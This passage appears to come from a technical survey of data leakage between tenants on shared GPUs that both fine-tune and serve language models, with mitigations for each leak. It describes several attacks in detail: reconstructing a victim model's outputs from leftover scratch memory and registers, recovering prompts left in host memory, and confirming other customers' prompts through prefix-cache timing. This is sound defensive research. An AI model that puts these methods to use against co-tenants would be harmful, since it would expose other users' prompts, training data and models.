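| Page migration (PAGE404) | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4 seconds | 9 hours | 305 days |
| NVLink delays (NVBleed) | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1 hour | 37 days |
| L2 cache over NVLink (Dutta and colleagues) | 31.6 million | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 hours |

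Sending even an adapter through the host-memory channel would take months, but a key would take thirteen seconds, which is short enough to be a risk. If the key decrypts an encrypted copy of the weights that the attacker can already download, the attacker doesn't need to send the 28 GB through the channel.

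## Data left behind in memory

Residual data is what memory still holds after its owner releases it. An attacker may be able to read prompts or training examples from it directly, rather than having to infer a victim's activity from timing. For example, a fine-tuning job that starts at midnight could find prompts from a service that stopped at eleven.

Wiping memory between owners keeps the next owner from reading leftover data, but a prompt or training example passes through several kinds of memory, and no single party clears them all.

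| Place | What may remain | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory | Weights, adapters, KV caches, activations | The driver, when memory moves between processes; the framework or serving program, for memory that it keeps and reuses |
| On-chip scratch memory | Inputs and weights of the last kernel | Hardware or driver; the kernel itself as a workaround |
| Registers | Numbers the last kernel was working on | Hardware or driver |
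| Host memory | Prompt text, training examples, swapped-out caches | The program while it runs; the operating system after it exits |
| Disks | Logs, stored caches, checkpoints | The application and the operator |

Software can clear memory between customers only if it detects when the memory passes from one to the other. The driver can detect this when one process releases device memory and another allocates it. But PyTorch and most serving programs keep the memory they obtain and reuse it themselves, so the driver doesn't detect when they reuse one customer's memory for another customer's data.

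### Early GPUs cleared memory by accident

In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) tested NVIDIA GPUs with two small programs. The first wrote recognizable strings to device memory and released it. The second allocated memory and searched it for those strings. Between the two runs, the researchers switched users, restarted the operating system, reset the GPU, or destroyed the virtual machine and started a new one.

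The result depended on error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair memory errors. With ECC off, the strings survived everything except a hard reboot, and even a new virtual machine could read what the previous one had left. With ECC on, the GPU's memory was usually empty because loading the driver cleared it. The researchers concluded that the driver cleared memory only to make ECC work, since the same driver cleared nothing with ECC off.

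This accidental protection failed if the driver stayed loaded between programs, and a second user could then read the first user's data even with ECC on. On a shared node, the serving program keeps the driver loaded all day, so a fine-tuning job started beside it would probably have had the same access.

Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on by default, but customers could turn it off. The researchers didn't try to read another customer's data, because they couldn't be sure of getting the same physical machine. Amazon told them it was already addressing the problem before it handed machines to new customers.

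*CUDA Leaks*, an earlier study from 2013, found leaks through device memory, scratch memory and registers, and recovered an encryption key from device memory. Both studies used GPUs that are now many generations old, so they don't show what current drivers do.

### LeftoverLocals

Ten years later, the security company Trail of Bits found a leak in on-chip scratch memory, a small, fast area in each compute unit where a kernel keeps data it uses repeatedly. NVIDIA calls this shared memory. OpenCL, a programming framework for GPUs from many vendors, calls it local memory, so the leak was named LeftoverLocals.

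Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that some GPU platforms didn't clear scratch memory between kernels, even when the kernels belonged to different users. An attacker's kernel could therefore recover what the last kernel left there by reading the memory before writing to it. Such a kernel can be under ten lines long and needs no special privileges.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of scratch memory each. One run of the attacker's kernel can therefore read

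84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB

The victim was chatting with a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The model has about 33 layers, and 5.5 MB per layer adds up to about 181 MB per query. The attacker used this data to reconstruct the model's answers:

1. The attacker collected leftovers from several queries. About 80 MB per query consisted of model weights, which is enough to recognize a publicly available model. The attacker could then download the same model.
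2. The attacker looked for leftovers from the output layer, which turns a vector of numbers into the next token. The layer's weights take up about 128 MB, but the input vector is only about 4 KB, so it fits in scratch memory. A 4 KB block of numbers with zeros on both sides almost always came from this layer.
3. The attacker multiplied the stolen vector by the downloaded weights, which gave the token that the victim's model had just produced.

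Repeating the last two steps for each token reproduced the answer. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but a reader could easily tell what the model had written.

For the demonstration, the researchers replaced llama.cpp's matrix-vector multiplication routine with a more typical one, which made the attack simpler. The attacker needs the model's weights, so a fully private model would be harder to attack. Fine-tuning a public model wouldn't necessarily prevent the attack, because a LoRA adapter may leave the output layer unchanged, in which case the public weights would still work for step 3.

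Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not on Intel hardware. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected. The researchers suggest that NVIDIA may have avoided the problem because earlier studies had exposed similar leaks on its GPUs.

Programmers can protect themselves by overwriting scratch memory at the end of every kernel. But *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) warns that a compiler may remove the overwriting code because nothing later in the kernel reads the result. Most users also rely on kernels deep inside other people's libraries. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, expected a full solution to require hardware makers, library developers, programmers and standards bodies to work together.

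By January 2024, Imagination had released a fix, and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, though a MacBook with an M2 still leaked data. Qualcomm had fixed some chips, but SC Media reported that others, such as the Snapdragon 835, might still be vulnerable. These chips are mostly for phones and personal computers, so AMD's response matters more for servers. It also covers a leak through registers.

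### Registers

In the same month, *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) reported that GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA could leak the contents of registers. The attacker's kernel reads a register before writing to it and copies the leftover value to memory. Programs in ordinary GPU languages can't always do this, so the researchers edited the compiled code.

The NVIDIA GPU in the study, an RTX 2070, leaked only values that the victim's kernel had written to memory, and only those from half of each group of 32 threads. This is still enough to expose a neural network's intermediate results, because PyTorch runs each layer as a separate kernel, which must write its output to memory for the next kernel to use. The researchers attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an NVIDIA GPU and report that they could reconstruct its output from leaked registers. They assumed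 that the attacker knew which model was running and had a copy of it.

Registers also make a fast covert channel. On the RTX 2070, a cooperating sender transmitted up to 240.7 million bits per second. At that rate, sending the 28 GB of weights from the previous section's comparison would take about 15 minutes, instead of two hours through the L2 cache over NVLink.

NVIDIA's GPUs weren't vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, but at least one, the RTX 2070, leaked data through its registers. That is a consumer card, and the study didn't test data center GPUs such as the H100.

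### AMD's fixes

AMD offers the same remedy for both leaks, a new operating mode that prevents processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD's notice on LeftoverLocals, and *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, both describe this mode. For the MI300X, a data center GPU, AMD released a driver update in May 2024 that addresses the leak between virtual machines. Addressing the leak between processes on the same machine requires version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's software platform for GPU computing. The MI210 didn't get its fix for virtual machines until June 2025.

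The mode is off by default, so a server with the latest driver may still leak until an administrator turns it on. It also makes separate fine-tuning and serving processes take turns, as they do under time slicing, which conflicts with the purpose of sharing. AMD expects a larger slowdown when more processes would otherwise have run together. An operator can reasonably leave the mode off when both jobs belong to one trusted owner, but not when renting the same GPU to strangers.

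In February 2025, AMD disclosed a leak in device memory itself, known by its number in the public catalog of security flaws, CVE-2024-36353. Its Linux drivers didn't clear enough device memory, so a malicious process could read what another process on the same GPU had left behind. According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, the flaw affects:

- Radeon RX 5000, 6000 and 7000 cards
- Radeon PRO W5000, W6000 and W7000 cards
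- many Ryzen and some Athlon processors with built-in graphics

AMD fixed the driver in Linux kernel 6.10 and in its own Radeon driver package of May 2025. The Instinct data center GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X are not affected, and AMD doesn't believe that products using ROCm are either, so most large AMD servers were probably safe. For three Radeon PRO data center cards, the V520, V620 and V710, AMD only asks customers to contact their representative. The flaw is essentially the one that Maurice and colleagues found on NVIDIA GPUs, and it remained in AMD's drivers for a decade.

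### What NVIDIA's statements cover

NVIDIA's reply about LeftoverLocals concerned scratch memory, but prompts, KV caches and adapters spend far more time in device memory. NVIDIA's reference documentation for cudaMalloc, CUDA's basic function for allocating device memory, states that the memory is not cleared. A program therefore can't rely on receiving zeros, but this statement doesn't establish whether the driver wipes memory that last belonged to a different process, which is the case that matters between tenants.

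On a shared node, device memory can also pass from one user to another when an administrator deletes a MIG partition, gives a virtual GPU to a new virtual machine, or resets the GPU between customers. There is no guarantee in the reply or the cudaMalloc entry that the old contents are gone after these steps. Caution is warranted because Maurice and colleagues found that a reset cleared memory with ECC on but left it intact with ECC off.

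An operator can test for data left in memory by writing known strings, carrying out the step being tested and then searching for the strings. A driver update could change the result, so the test belongs in the checks that follow every update.

Operators could also overwrite the memory themselves, but they may miss some of it. Maurice and colleagues wrote a program that allocated as much device memory as it could and filled it. The program missed some areas because the free memory was fragmented, and the researchers recovered old data from them. They could read those areas without allocating any memory because they had administrator rights and accessed the GPU's physical memory directly over PCIe. Clearing memory on release would stop such an attacker, but clearing it only when a new owner allocates it wouldn't.

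### Prompts in host memory

The CPU handles a prompt's text before the GPU does, so host memory also holds copies of it. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) examined how much of the text remains there. They put a unique random code in each prompt, sent the prompts to llama.cpp and searched the program's memory for the codes after it had answered.

Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies. In a longer test, 12 users sent requests to the same program one after another. At the end, the researchers recovered prompts from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB.

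The program duplicates text as it works. For example, when text outgrows its buffer, the program copies it to a larger one and releases the old one. The memory allocator, the part of the software that manages released memory, then keeps the old buffer for later use without erasing it, so a copy of the text remains in memory.

The researchers modified llama.cpp to overwrite some of these buffers and to clear the KV cache after use. This reduced the recovered text by 69%, to 3.35 MB, but prompts from 11 of the 12 users were still recoverable. Clearing the KV cache changed the average request time by less than 0.6%. Overwriting therefore adds little delay, at least for the KV cache, but finding every copy of the data is hard.

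With part of a 9-billion-parameter model running on the GPU, all 16 codes from three requests also remained in host memory, and they were still there ten seconds later. After the program exited, the researchers found no codes in the memory regions they examined, although this doesn't prove that the physical memory had been overwritten. Operating systems normally fill host memory with zeros before giving it to a new process, so restarting the serving program between customers should keep the next customer from reading old prompts. But restarting requires reloading the model, which can take minutes.

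The study covers consumer software and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It didn't measure leftover prompts in vLLM or SGLang, which are more common on large servers. In its threat model, the attacker's program runs under the same user account as the serving program. A cloud provider would normally run different customers' jobs under separate accounts or in separate containers, which should prevent one job from reading another's host memory. Leftover prompts would still be exposed if fine-tuning ran inside the serving program, or if a crash report copied that program's memory to disk.

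### Disks and checkpoints

Text saved to disk can remain after a program closes and after a restart. Ibrahim and colleagues found prompts in a plain-text log that LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, had written days earlier. The installation they tested had a setting for logging sensitive data turned on. After they turned it off and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they examined. In the same test, Ollama, a similar program, left no prompts on disk.

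Fine-tuning creates more files than serving does. A job typically keeps its training examples on a local disk and saves checkpoints so it can resume after an interruption. An adapter checkpoint may be only tens of megabytes, but it contains the customer's finished product. The GPU driver doesn't manage these files, so the operator has to delete them before the next customer uses the disk. Ordinary deletion may only mark the space as free, as releasing memory does. If the operator encrypts each customer's files with a separate key, destroying the key makes any remaining data unreadable.

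### A hard case: a cache page becomes another customer's activations

Suppose a provider keeps the KV cache and the saved activations of fine-tuning in one shared pool, as MOLT does. When customer A's request ends, the pool gives one of its pages to customer B's fine-tuning job. The pool never returned the page to the driver, so neither the driver nor the operating system cleared it, and it still contains A's keys and values. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed prompts from such data.

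Ordinary training code writes an activation before reading it, so B wouldn't normally see A's data. But a bug could expose that data, and if B supplies the training code, B could deliberately have it read the page.

A program that only serves inference also reuses memory this way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that vLLM keeps the KV cache in one large buffer, divides it into blocks of typically 16 tokens, and reuses blocks from its own list of free ones. If nothing clears a block and a new request fills only five of its 16 token slots, the other 11 still hold an earlier request's keys and values. Only the program's own record of the new request's length keeps attention from reading them.

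Such records can be wrong. *KVGuard* (2026) presents a tool for detecting memory errors in KV caches, and reports 29 past bugs of this kind in vLLM and SGLang and eight new ones. Not every such bug would show one user's data to another, but each is a failure of the software that keeps their data apart. *KVGuard* recommends the tool for testing and debugging. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it increases the time per token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang.

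Clearing the page before B receives it would remove A's data. The minimum time this takes is the amount of memory divided by the memory bandwidth, which is 3.35 TB/s on an H100:

| Memory to clear | Size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 2 MB | 0.6 microseconds |
| One chunk in Harli | 128 MB | 38 microseconds |
| Growth of a KV cache in a burst | 5 GB | 1.5 milliseconds |
| A whole H100 | 80 GB | 24 milliseconds |

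Clearing takes longer in real systems, because they also have to find the pages and start the work. In MOLT, taking pages from the pool and filling them with zeros took 0.44 to 0.72 milliseconds for up to 64 MiB on a single H100 or B200. Bandwidth alone would allow about 0.02 milliseconds on the H100. Above 64 MiB, the time grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 with each doubling of the size. Even 0.72 milliseconds is less than 2% of a 40-millisecond target for one token, so speed is not a good reason to skip clearing.

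MOLT clears pages when they move to the KV cache. Yang and colleagues don't say whether it also clears them when they move back, as in this example, and they don't present the clearing as a privacy measure. SIRIUS clears memory in both directions. Wang and colleagues say that this is to protect privacy and that it has a negligible effect on handover time.

Clearing a page removes its old contents but not the previous owner's access to it. To save time, SIRIUS records a page's new owner immediately but leaves the page mapped to the training job's addresses until that job next allocates memory. Before that happens, malicious training code could in principle read what the serving program writes there. In a pool shared by customers who don't trust each other, the system would also have to remove the old owner's access before the new owner writes to the page.

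## Leaks inside one program that both trains and serves

A single program that trains and serves from one copy of the model uses the GPU most efficiently, but it has the weakest boundary between customers. Address spaces, MIG partitions and the driver's memory clearing only separate one program from another, so only the program's own code keeps its customers apart.

Combining customers' jobs can still save providers GPU capacity. *MuxTune* (Xue, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers run a separate instance for each job that uses LoRA or a similar method, which wastes that capacity. The MuxTune system instead runs several such jobs on one shared base model. It reached up to 2.33 times the throughput of earlier systems and cut memory use by a factor of up to 5.29.

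### What the program has to keep apart

| Data | How the program knows whose it is | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A label on each request or training example | Answer a user with another customer's model |
| Gradients | The adapter that each example passed through | Train one customer's data into another's adapter |
| Optimizer state | The trainer responsible for the adapter | Update an adapter wrongly |
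| KV cache entries | The request's list of memory blocks, and a key for reuse | Base an answer on another customer's prompt |
| Training examples | Their position in the batch | Mix one customer's text into another's results |

Loquetier, a system that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Loquetier*, built for LoRA fine-tuning and serving, shows how this bookkeeping works. It loads the base model once and creates a "virtual model" for each adapter. Suppose customer A is training on a 500-token example, a user of customer B has sent a 300-token prompt, and 20 users of customer C are each waiting for their next token. Loquetier processes all 820 tokens together:

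1. It puts the tokens into one matrix with 820 rows and computes their queries, keys and values. The base weights are the same for every row, but each row also uses its own customer's adapter.
2. It splits the matrix by row number into training, prefill and decode, runs attention on each part, and joins the results again.
3. It computes a separate loss, or prediction error, for each training job.
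4. It adds up the losses and runs one backward pass for all the jobs.
5. Each job's trainer updates its own adapter, and a mask keeps it from changing the others.

Adding the losses is safe because of a simple property of gradients. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two jobs and θ₁ is the first job's adapter, then

∂(L₁ + L₂)/∂θ₁ = ∂L₁/∂θ₁

since L₂ doesn't depend on θ₁. But this is true only if none of the second job's examples pass through the first job's adapter. If the program mislabels a single example, the text of one customer changes the adapter of another.

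FlexLLM (Oliaro et al.) relies on similar bookkeeping. It treats every adapter as a bypass, which takes one intermediate result from the base model and adds its own output to another. The base weights never change, so one customer's training can't alter the model that everyone else uses. However, fine-tuning and serving also share the buffers for intermediate results, so the same memory holds different customers' data at different times.

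### Correct updates are not a security guarantee

Zhang and colleagues use "isolation" to mean that adapters leave the base model unchanged and that each trainer updates only its own parameters. They describe no attacker and state no security goal. Oliaro and colleagues name three challenges for FlexLLM (memory use, interference with serving, and changing load) and do not include protecting customers from each other.

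Bookkeeping keeps honest customers' data apart as long as the code has no bugs, but research code often has them. When Zhang and colleagues tried to use FlexLLM as a baseline, its backward pass failed because the released code didn't connect several operations it needed. They also found that S-LoRA, a system for serving many adapters at once, frequently produced invalid numbers, possibly because some steps weren't synchronized. These reports come from a competing team and describe failed runs rather than leaks, but in a single program the same kind of code also has to keep customers' data apart.

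A provider can reduce the risk by running its own training code and accepting only training examples and settings from customers. Customer code inside the program could read any memory the program can read. Loquetier also makes it hard to move a customer's job into a separate process later, because a process that contains virtual models can't start child processes.

### How a fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

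Even a program without bugs can leak information through prefix caching. The program stores the keys and values of earlier prompts and reuses them for any new prompt that starts with the same tokens. This saves work because many prompts begin alike, for instance when a company puts the same instructions before every user's question. Reuse doesn't change the answer, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

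Reuse also makes the first token arrive sooner, because the program can skip much of the prefill. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

The difference can be easy to detect. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces an advisory about it from vLLM's developers, *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025). When prompts shared only their first eight tokens, the attacker's timings had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a cached prompt would look faster than an uncached one in about 99% of comparisons.

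### An audit of 17 commercial services

To find out which companies shared caches between customers, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The Stanford researchers played both victim and attacker:

1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which no real customer would have sent.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the first token.
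3. For comparison, the attacker timed a completely new random prompt.
4. After 250 measurements of each kind, a statistical test compared the two sets of times. The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

The researchers ran the test first with a single account, then with two users in one organization, and finally with users who had no connection. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared at least one cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing among all customers was found in a model that converts text into numbers for search, not in a chat model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated.

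The attacker could pick out some cached prompts with almost no false alarms but missed others. Accuracy fell to chance for very short prompts. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its replies, but the researchers couldn't detect the hits from timing, so caching doesn't always produce a usable timing signal.

Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess ends the search. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because by then the attacker's own guess may be in the cache. The practical risk is therefore that an attacker confirms a specific guess, such as a known form letter with a particular name near the beginning.

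The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the shared cache in its search model.

### When a reseller undoes the separation

Separate caches for each account protect customers only if each customer has their own account. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, normally under its own account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested whether OpenRouter's users therefore share a cache. The tests, in November and December 2025, used 4,096-token prompts that shared their first 95%. Fahey looked for faster replies and checked how many tokens providers reported reading from the cache.

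| Provider | Two accounts, direct | Two OpenRouter users, OpenRouter's account | Two OpenRouter users, own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | First token 42 ms sooner on average | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

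OpenAI's 4.8% is far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting sharing from these reports. But two random prompts wouldn't share thousands of tokens by accident, so even a few hits indicate that the cache was not fully separate. The warning that attackers could reconstruct whole prompts has less support, because the Stanford researchers whose method the study adapts couldn't do this.

Caching policies also change quickly. Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in the 2024 audit but separated direct accounts a year later. Groq showed no caching in 2024 but had it by late 2025.

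Fahey proposes that gateways send providers an identifier for each user and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. Until they do, users can protect themselves by supplying their own provider accounts. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted it.

The same problem could arise on a shared node if the serving program can identify which application sent a request but not which of the application's customers it came from.

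### Why a cache entry needs an adapter and an owner

With LoRA, identical text no longer guarantees identical keys and values. If an adapter changes the matrix that computes keys, then the key for a token with input x is

k = W x + B A x

and B and A differ between customers. An adapter that leaves this matrix alone still changes the keys in later layers, because it changes their inputs. If the program reused a cache entry from one adapter for another, the answer would be wrong, and it would partly reflect another customer's fine-tuning. An adapter also changes with every training step, so a program that serves an adapter during training has to discard old entries or record which version produced them.

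Two customers who both use the plain base model need separate cache entries for privacy. A shared entry makes the second customer's reply faster, which can reveal that someone else sent the same text. A programmer who tests only for correct answers could easily miss this, because the keys and values are the same for both customers and sharing them doesn't change the answers.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, express the requirement as a rule about the key under which the program stores an entry (this is a label for lookup, unrelated to the keys in attention):

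key = H(S(d, m), id)

S converts the input d and its metadata m into a standard form, and id identifies the customer or group. The hash function H turns the standard form and id into a short key. Two different values of id must never give the same key. On a node that runs fine-tuning, the metadata should include the adapter and its version.

The hash function also matters, because two different prompts with the same hash would share a cache entry. vLLM's developers warned of predictable collisions in their prefix cache in an advisory, OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025). The main danger is a wrong or manipulated answer, not exposure of a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the prefix caches of five of seven serving frameworks allowed collisions. They informed the developers, and two of the five, vLLM and AIBrix, adopted their proposed fixes.

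According to Gu and colleagues, separate caches should slow replies only slightly, because unrelated users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could instead keep a shared cache and delay fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. Users would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save GPU time.

Training examples need the same protection. DeltaServe submits them to the serving software as requests. If such a system stored them in a cache that customers share, a fast reply could reveal text from someone's training data.

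### A fine-tuning job's speed as a measure of traffic

A customer could also estimate serving traffic from the speed of their own fine-tuning job, if the job gets only the capacity left over from serving. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning slowed as the request rate rose from 1 to 2.5 per second and recovered as the rate fell back to 1.

Serving requests slows fine-tuning enough to notice. Loquetier fine-tuned at about 40% of its normal speed on average when it was also serving requests. FlexLLM slows down less. Oliaro and colleagues report that it keeps over 76% of peak fine-tuning progress at peak demand, although their throughput figures for the two larger models suggest a somewhat bigger slowdown than that.

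These measurements establish the slowdown, but the leak itself is an inference from the design. A simple model shows what a customer could calculate:

traffic ≈ (v₀ − v) / c

Here v₀ is the job's speed without any requests, v is its current speed, and c is the slowdown per unit of traffic. A customer wouldn't know c, so they couldn't count requests. But if their job processed 5,000 tokens per second at night and 3,500 at ten in the morning, they could tell that the morning was busier.

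What they learn depends on how the provider reports progress. If each step takes three seconds and the provider shows a log entry every 100 steps, as Loquetier did in its tests, the customer gets one measurement every five minutes. This would hide a ten-second burst but show the daily pattern. A customer who sees only when the job started and finished would learn at most the average load. Other fine-tuning jobs and differences in the length of training examples would add noise.

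The speed reflects the combined requests on the GPU, so it would reveal little about any one company on a server with hundreds of customers, but a lot if the server runs only one company's model.

Inference users might also detect fine-tuning by timing the tokens they receive. In the earlier scheduling example, fine-tuning could lengthen an iteration from 60 to 100 milliseconds, a change users could see even though requests would still meet their target.

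A provider could report progress less often, or run fine-tuning at a constant speed that it can sustain at peak load. The constant speed would hide the pattern but waste the idle capacity that sharing is meant to use.

### Faults that mixed users' data

Serving software can also leak data directly from one request to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) records a bug in vLLM that could give one user part or all of another user's answer if it processed both requests in the same batch. vLLM's developers fixed the bug in version 0.27.0. The entry rates its severity as medium, partly because it is hard to trigger.

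*PYSEC-2026-3403* (OSV, 2026) lists a different bug, in versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0, that let leftover GPU memory enter a model's calculations without any error message. That memory could contain data from other users' requests. This is less direct than receiving someone else's answer, because the old data would first pass through the model and might not be recognizable in the output.

Unexpected output alone doesn't prove a leak. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) describes a suspected problem with uninitialized memory in vLLM's handling of the KV cache, but marks the report as disputed. A third party pointed out that vLLM may batch the same request with different requests each time, which changes the rounding and can change the answer. An operator testing for leaks should therefore look for recognizable data from another request, not just answers that vary.

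These bugs occurred in programs that only served requests. Loquetier and FlexLLM send training tokens through the same kernels as users' tokens, so a similar bug could mix training data into an answer, or a user's prompt into a training step. Mixing during training could do more lasting harm than a misdirected answer, which affects one request. An adapter trained on another customer's data may retain some of it after the developers fix the bug, and the provider would have to find and retrain every affected adapter.

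## Virtual machines, confidential computing and physical separation

A provider that calls its GPUs "isolated" may mean that other tenants can't read the customer's data, that they can't learn about the customer's activity by timing their own work, or that the machine's operator can't read the data. A boundary can provide one of these protections without the others. An ordinary virtual machine, for example, stops other tenants from reading its memory, but the operator can read all of it.

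The table compares the main boundaries on all three questions. "Through a flaw" means the attacker first needs a bug in whatever enforces the boundary. The answers assume the operator clears memory and disks between customers.

| Boundary | Can another tenant read the data? | Can another tenant time the activity? | Can the operator read the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with its own GPU | Through a flaw | Yes | Yes |
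| MIG partition | Through a flaw | Yes, on several GPU models | Yes |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Through a flaw | Probably, through links or host memory | Yes |
| Confidential virtual machine with a whole GPU | Through a flaw | Possibly | Through a flaw or a physical attack |
| Whole server | No other tenant is present | Only from outside, by timing replies | Yes, unless it also uses confidential computing |

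### Containers and their shared driver

Containers on one machine share the host's operating system, including its GPU driver. If a serving container uses GPU 0 and a fine-tuning container uses GPU 1, each has its own device memory, but the same driver controls what both can access. A bug in the driver or the operating system could let one container reach the other's data. NVIDIA has also fixed several flaws in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. These flaws could let a malicious container take control of the host.

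Containers do little to prevent timing attacks. On the GH200, one tenant could detect another's activity through the shared driver. Song and colleagues found that their host-memory signal also crossed between containers and between Unix users, because neither containers nor user accounts partition the memory controller.

An operator can strengthen the boundary by putting each container in a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers describe a design that does this with Kata Containers, software that starts containers inside small virtual machines.

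### A whole GPU or a whole server

When a whole GPU is passed through to a customer's virtual machine, only the driver inside that machine uses the GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Each tenant has a separate operating system and driver, so a driver bug in one machine doesn't directly expose another. The tenants still depend on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and on the memory limits that the IOMMU enforces.

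Passthrough also prevents unrelated users from sharing a GPU's memory. This matters because the GPUHammer and GPUBreach attacks showed that a program can flip bits in some GPUs' memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, which can corrupt other programs' data or give the attacker access to it.

Virtual machines on separate GPUs may still share NVLink connections and memory controllers. The NVBleed attack worked across virtual machines on Google Cloud. The host-memory signal would probably also cross between virtual machines that share a memory controller, although Song and colleagues report it crossing only between processes, containers and users.

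The operator can read everything in an ordinary virtual machine, including data on the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that host administrators can normally read and change device memory over PCIe. An employee with enough access could copy a customer's adapter while the job is running.

When a customer rents a whole server, no other customer can run code that competes for its caches, links or memory controllers, but users can still time a service's replies over the network. The customer pays for all eight GPUs even if the work needs only five, and nobody else's jobs can use the other three.

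### How GPU confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the only boundary here that protects a customer from the operator. It combines a protected virtual machine on the CPU with a protected mode on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur and Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware.
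2. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. This requires Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 such keys.
4. The GPU proves what it is, which is called attestation. It signs a report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA built into the chip. The report contains measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The customer's software checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
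5. If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready, and only then does the driver accept work.
6. To send a prompt to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.
7. Before the host can access the GPU's memory again, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes the protected region.

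Customers have to carry out the check in step 4 themselves, or have someone they trust do it, because a customer who distrusts the operator can't rely on the operator's own check.

The H100 keeps data unencrypted in its device memory because its compute units have to work on it, and a firewall blocks access from the host. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 16 MB of the address range through which the host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of fields that returned values from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 fields). NVIDIA has not published what all of these remaining fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether any are dangerous.

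The rules for assigning GPUs also limit sharing. NVIDIA (2025) introduced support in its August 2025 release notes for several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper node, each with a single GPU. The newer container design requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that needs several GPUs must take all of them. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* says that a virtual machine must take all the GPUs even for single-GPU assignments, which conflicts with the release notes. A provider that plans to put several confidential customers on one node should first confirm with NVIDIA which rule applies.

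### What encryption does not hide

Encryption hides what data contains, but not when a program sends it or how long the work takes. A model that takes three seconds to write an answer still takes about three seconds in confidential mode. A neighbor who can detect when the GPU is busy can estimate the answer's length without decrypting anything.

NVIDIA's confidential mode disables performance counters and CUDA's event timers, but programs can still read the GPU's global timer, which Song and colleagues' attacker used. Their exact attack would probably fail from inside a confidential virtual machine, because it needs the GPU to read host memory directly, which confidential mode prevents. An attacker might time accesses to host memory from the CPU instead, but whether that would work is an open question.

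The operator can observe more than a neighbor can. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable. From the host, the operator can see when the driver issues commands, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the metadata. How long one type of memory transfer took also depended on its size, at least for transfers of 4,096 bytes. The researchers reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the metadata and making transfer times less informative.

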